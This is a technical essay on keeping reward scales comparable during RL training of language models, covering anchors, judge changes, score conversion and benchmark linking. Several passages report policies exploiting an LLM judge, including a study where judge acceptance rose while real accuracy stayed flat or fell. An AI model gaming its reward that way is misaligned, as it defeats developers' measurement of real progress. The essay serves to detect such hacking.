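A reward curve alone can't show whether a policy has improved. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes a task on which the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260 of training, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The paper attributes the fall to changes in the rubric. Before adopting a new rubric, its program scores one recorded group of answers under both the old and new versions. The answers don't change, so any difference in reward must come from the rubric.

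A training team can apply the same idea to a whole run by setting aside anchors, answers that stay unchanged from start to finish.

### What to measure

The anchors should range from poor to excellent, and people should rate them before training begins. The team scores them again at every checkpoint and after every change of judge, rubric or reference population. It also samples the policy's fresh answers to a fixed set of test prompts. It records the raw reward and the percentile separately for both the anchors and the fresh answers. People, or a judge not used in training, then rate the fresh answers without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

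| Cause | Anchors' raw rewards | Anchors' percentiles | Fresh answers' raw rewards | Independent ratings of fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Same | Same | Rise | Rise |
| Stronger population | Same | Fall | Same | Same |
| Stricter judge | Fall | Fall | Fall | Same |
| Policy exploits the judge | Same | Same | Rise | Same or fall |

The third row assumes that the percentiles still come from the old judge's stored scores.

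In the sky example, answer B's percentile fell from 0.70 to 0.175 when the policy trained against its own answers, but B's raw reward stayed at 5, which suggests that the population changed. A drop in raw reward from 5 to 4 would have suggested that the judge had changed. Several causes can act at once, so the team should change one thing at a time and score the anchors before and after. Human raters can drift too, and mixing a few anchors into each batch they rate will reveal it.

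For some tasks, a team can build anchors of known quality without human ratings. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) checked an automatic grader of programming work this way. The grader always passed the developers' accepted change and never passed an empty change, a change meant for another task or padding. It passed 8 to 28 per cent of the changes that covered only the first half of the files.

### How many anchors it takes

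*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested anchors on judges that monitor AI products. A strong judge scored a sample of the product's new answers and, at regular intervals, one anchor with a human rating. The monitoring system attributed the change to the judge if the anchors' scores moved relative to the human ratings, and to the product if only the new answers' scores fell.

Li then switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 new answers, the monitor detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five new answers, it detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries.

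Small shifts are easier to detect when a training team rescores all its anchors. Suppose the difference between two judges' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across anchors. The standard error of the average shift is then 0.028 with 50 anchors and 0.014 with 200, so a shift of 0.05 is clearly distinguishable from noise only with the larger set.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. When Li repeated an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level after every new anchor score, the test raised an alarm in 75 per cent of runs in which nothing had changed. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 3 per cent. More simply, a team with 20 checkpoints could test each one at a significance level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

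### When the judge changes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when developers replace a judge with a newer version. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table covers proposals outside their set of 48 anchors. The third column shows how much of the top 30 per cent changed between versions, and the fourth shows how far this exceeded the change between two runs of the same judge.

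| New judge | Average shift (standard deviations) | Change in top 30% | Excess over repeat runs (points) | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 | 86% |

Gemma's average shift could have been due to chance, but its ranking changed the most after allowing for ordinary noise. The new Mistral judge gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same judge could still distinguish good from bad in code reviews. Anchors therefore need to resemble the answers the judge will score in training.

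Zhang and Yang distinguish a moved zero point, a changed order and a loss of resolution. A moved zero point makes stored percentiles, pass marks and progress charts unreliable, though it cancels out within a GRPO group scored by one judge. A changed order alters which answers training reinforces. A loss of resolution leaves groups without a training signal.

Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls to the judges. A team using it rejects the new judge if more than half of the anchors get the same score, or if the judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones. If the two judges' rankings differ from each other more than either judge's ranking differs between repeat runs, the team rescores everything or keeps the old judge. It converts scores only if the new judge passes both tests. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but then applied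 them unchanged to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new judge passed, and converting its scores cut disagreement about which proposals to accept from 33 to 19 per cent. A pure change of zero point may be rare, however, since all three open judges failed the ranking test on the full set of proposals.

### Converting old scores to new ones

Suppose the anchors have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 on the old reward scale, and a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the new one. The simplest link matches scores that lie equally many standard deviations from the anchors' mean:

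$$r_{\text{old}} = 5.0 + \frac{2.0}{0.5}\,(r_{\text{new}} - 0.4)$$

A new score of 0.9 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it corresponds to 7.0 on the old scale. An old pass mark of 6.0 becomes 0.65. If the policy trains on raw rewards, the KL penalty needs converting too. One point on the new scale equals four on the old, so dividing β by four keeps the same balance between reward and penalty.

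Suppose the old reference population's scores also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. An answer that scores 7.0 beats 84 per cent of them. The team then adopts a stronger reference model, whose answers average 0.9 on the new scale, or 7.0 on the old. The same answer's recorded reward drops from 7.0 to 0.9 and its percentile from 84 to 50, but its score converted to the old scale is still 7.0. If the new population has the same spread as the old, an answer now needs 9.0 on the old scale, instead of 7.0, to pass a filter set at the 84th percentile.

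Converted scores are more reliable for averages than for single answers. If the two judges' anchor scores have a correlation of 0.9, a single answer's converted score typically differs from the old judge's score by about 0.9 points. If the new judge ranks two answers in a different order than the old judge did, no formula of this kind can restore the old order.

When Zhang and Yang fitted such a line to 24 anchors, it failed to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals for either Qwen or Gemma. The old Gemma judge had scored the anchors within a range of two points, which was too narrow to determine the slope. Larger random samples usually corrected the average gap for Qwen but not for Gemma. Even a line fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another.

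### Public scales

AI benchmarks pose a similar problem, because old ones become too easy and new ones have different scales. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and left out any model with three or fewer results, since only shared models connect the scales. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

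$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Adding a constant to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does a change of unit. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Claude 2.0, with a capability of 1.40, should score 80 per cent on it, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93 per cent.

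*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this kind of link suits language models well, because a model can answer every question while a human examinee rarely can. But the link assumes that a single number describes a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images. If most of the shared models came from one company, their particular strengths would distort the link.

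Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale's zero and unit. Epoch fits all the data together, so a model's score can shift slightly when results for other models are added. Scores compared over time should therefore come from the same fit.

Leaderboards based on pairwise comparisons need an anchor because, like Bradley-Terry rewards, their ratings have no natural zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on GDPval-AA v2.1, a test of professional work. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that human experts' work is near 1000 on the version 2 scale. A single fixed model makes ratings comparable in level, but it can't reveal a change in the judges, because its rating is 1600 by definition. To detect such a change,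 the organisers would have to track the gaps between the ratings of several unchanged models.

### What to record

Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, records changes to its ratings in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. According to the log, on 12 May 2026 Arena began to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. These comparisons had longer and harder prompts. Voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each of these two biases to its Bradley-Terry model.

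On 30 September, Arena changed how it scores steerability. The old score credited models for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so a model that made no mistakes earned nothing. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. Arena promised to recalculate earlier results under the new definition, which is the right remedy because the change helps some models and hurts others, so no single formula can convert the old scores to new ones.

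A training team that re-norms its rewards should keep a similar log. The log should record the old and new reference answers, the model version and sampling settings that produced them, and the exact judge, prompt and rubric. It should include every anchor's score before and after the change, the conversion formula, and the range of scores the anchors cover. It should also list every setting that depends on the scale, such as pass marks, filters and β, and give the reason for the change. If the team then scores a few earlier checkpoints against the new population, it can draw one continuous progress curve.

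### How training undermines anchors

A link is valid only if the judge scores the anchors as it would other answers of the same quality. This fails if developers train the judge on the anchors, because it may keep scoring them correctly while its standard shifts for other answers. Repeatedly choosing the judge that agrees best with the anchors has a similar effect. Keeping a second set of anchors unused until the end of training gives some protection.

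The judge's standard may also shift on only some topics. If a new judge adds a point to every writing answer and takes a point off every mathematics answer, an evenly mixed anchor set shows no average change, so the conversion is wrong for both topics. When this kind of shift affects test questions, testers call it differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for it in translated benchmarks. It uses the questions whose relative difficulty varies least between languages as anchors to align the scales, then tests every other question for a remaining shift. A training team could run the same test across topics if it has enough anchors in each.

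Optimisation creates a further problem by leading the policy to answers unlike any anchor. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on school mathematics with GRPO and a fixed judge that couldn't see the correct solutions. The judge accepted a growing share of the answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. Anchors could not have revealed this because the judge had not changed, so detecting it requires independent ratings of fresh answers.

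*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measures how many new scores fall outside the range that trusted ratings cover, which gives a partial warning. If the judge scores the answers with trusted ratings between 1 and 9 and the policy's answers at 11, any conversion of the 11 to the trusted scale is a guess. But an answer that exploits the judge can score 8 and pass this check.

The team should therefore add newly rated answers from recent checkpoints while keeping the old anchors. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a comparable routine for a judge in commercial use. Each week people rate about 300 explanations, with fixed proportions of accepted, revised and rejected ones. The judge's agreement with people stayed within the normal range throughout a large test, but the reviewers found faults that the rubric didn't cover.

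### Recalibration between training rounds

Several methods update the reward model so that it stays accurate as the policy changes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model, which it trains on comparisons between the updated policy's answers and the previous policy's. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model continually during policy training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects for the shift in the policy's answers without collecting new answers or labels.

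A reward model's scale can shift even when the model becomes more accurate. *RLTHF* (2025) found that its retrained reward model gave a different distribution of rewards from the previous round's. Comparing average rewards across such rounds therefore requires anchors or an outside measure. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a larger "gold" reward model as its outside measure, in place of human labellers.

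*SERPO* (2026) comes closer to linking. It keeps one archive of good answers and one of bad answers, and rescales each criterion so that the bad archive's average becomes 0 and the good archive's becomes 1. But the archives change during training. If their averages on a criterion are 0.2 and 0.8, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.83. If the averages rise to 0.5 and 0.9, the same score becomes 0.50. The rescaling keeps the rewards spread out, but the archives act as a refreshed population rather than a fixed set of anchors.

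Methods that revise rubrics face the same difficulty. In RARE (Tian and colleagues), rewards always run from 0 to 1, but a reward of 0.8 may reflect different achievements before and after the program replaces a criterion. *MetaRubric* keeps its rubric fixed within each training stage and revises it only between stages, clarifying criteria without changing their core meaning. Rewards within a stage are therefore comparable, so a team would need to rescore the anchors only between stages.

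### An experiment to separate the explanations

Many of the comparisons between relative and absolute rewards changed the judge, the information it saw or the KL penalty along with the reward scale. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with one frozen scorer that applies a fixed rubric to each answer separately. There is a precedent for such a scorer in *JET* (2026), which tunes a judge on labelled examples and then freezes it before adapting anything else.

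The runs would differ only in how they convert the rubric score into a reward. One set would use the score's percentile among the initial model's answers, another would use its percentile among the current policy's answers, resampled every 50 steps, and a third would use the score itself. All would keep a KL penalty tied to the initial model. Refreshed percentiles tend to move a policy further at the same penalty coefficient β, so the researchers should compare checkpoints at equal KL divergence and repeat each run several times.

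Anchors would show which distinctions each policy has learned. For a pair of anchors, the researchers would measure how far training has raised the log-odds of the better answer over the worse one. For the sky example, with β = 0.1 and the earlier rubric scores of −0.2, 0.6 and 1, the formulas for the ideal policy predict these increases:

| Reward | Short correct answer (B) over wrong answer (A) | Fuller answer (C) over B |
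|---|---|---|
| Frozen percentiles | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Refreshed percentiles | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Rubric scores | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Frozen percentiles and rubric scores both give the first distinction about twice as much weight as the second. Refreshed percentiles give the first almost no weight once A and B are rare. If the real runs with refreshed percentiles still separated A from B clearly, the danger would be smaller than the theory predicts, perhaps because a model that learns early to avoid errors continues to avoid them.

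The experiment also needs prompts on which every reference answer is bad. Suppose 64 stored answers to a dangerous request have rubric scores between −0.8 and −0.3, and a refusal scores 0. The best stored answer has a percentile of 0.992 and a refusal has 1, so training on frozen percentiles at β = 0.1 raises the odds of refusing rather than giving that answer by only 8 per cent. Training on rubric scores multiplies those odds by 20. Refreshed percentiles multiply them by about 2.7 once a fifth of the policy's answers are refusals. The researchers should choose prompts that the initial model sometimes refuses, because no reward can reinforce an answer that never appears. They should remove those refusals from the stored population so that only bad answers remain. Raters who don't know which reward produced an answer would then judge the results. With 400 comparisons between two policies,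 the standard error of a win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

Further runs could test a falling standard by taking percentiles from a weaker model. If that model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the ideal policy gives the fuller answer 40 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent under the initial model's percentiles, even though the scorer still ranks that answer first.
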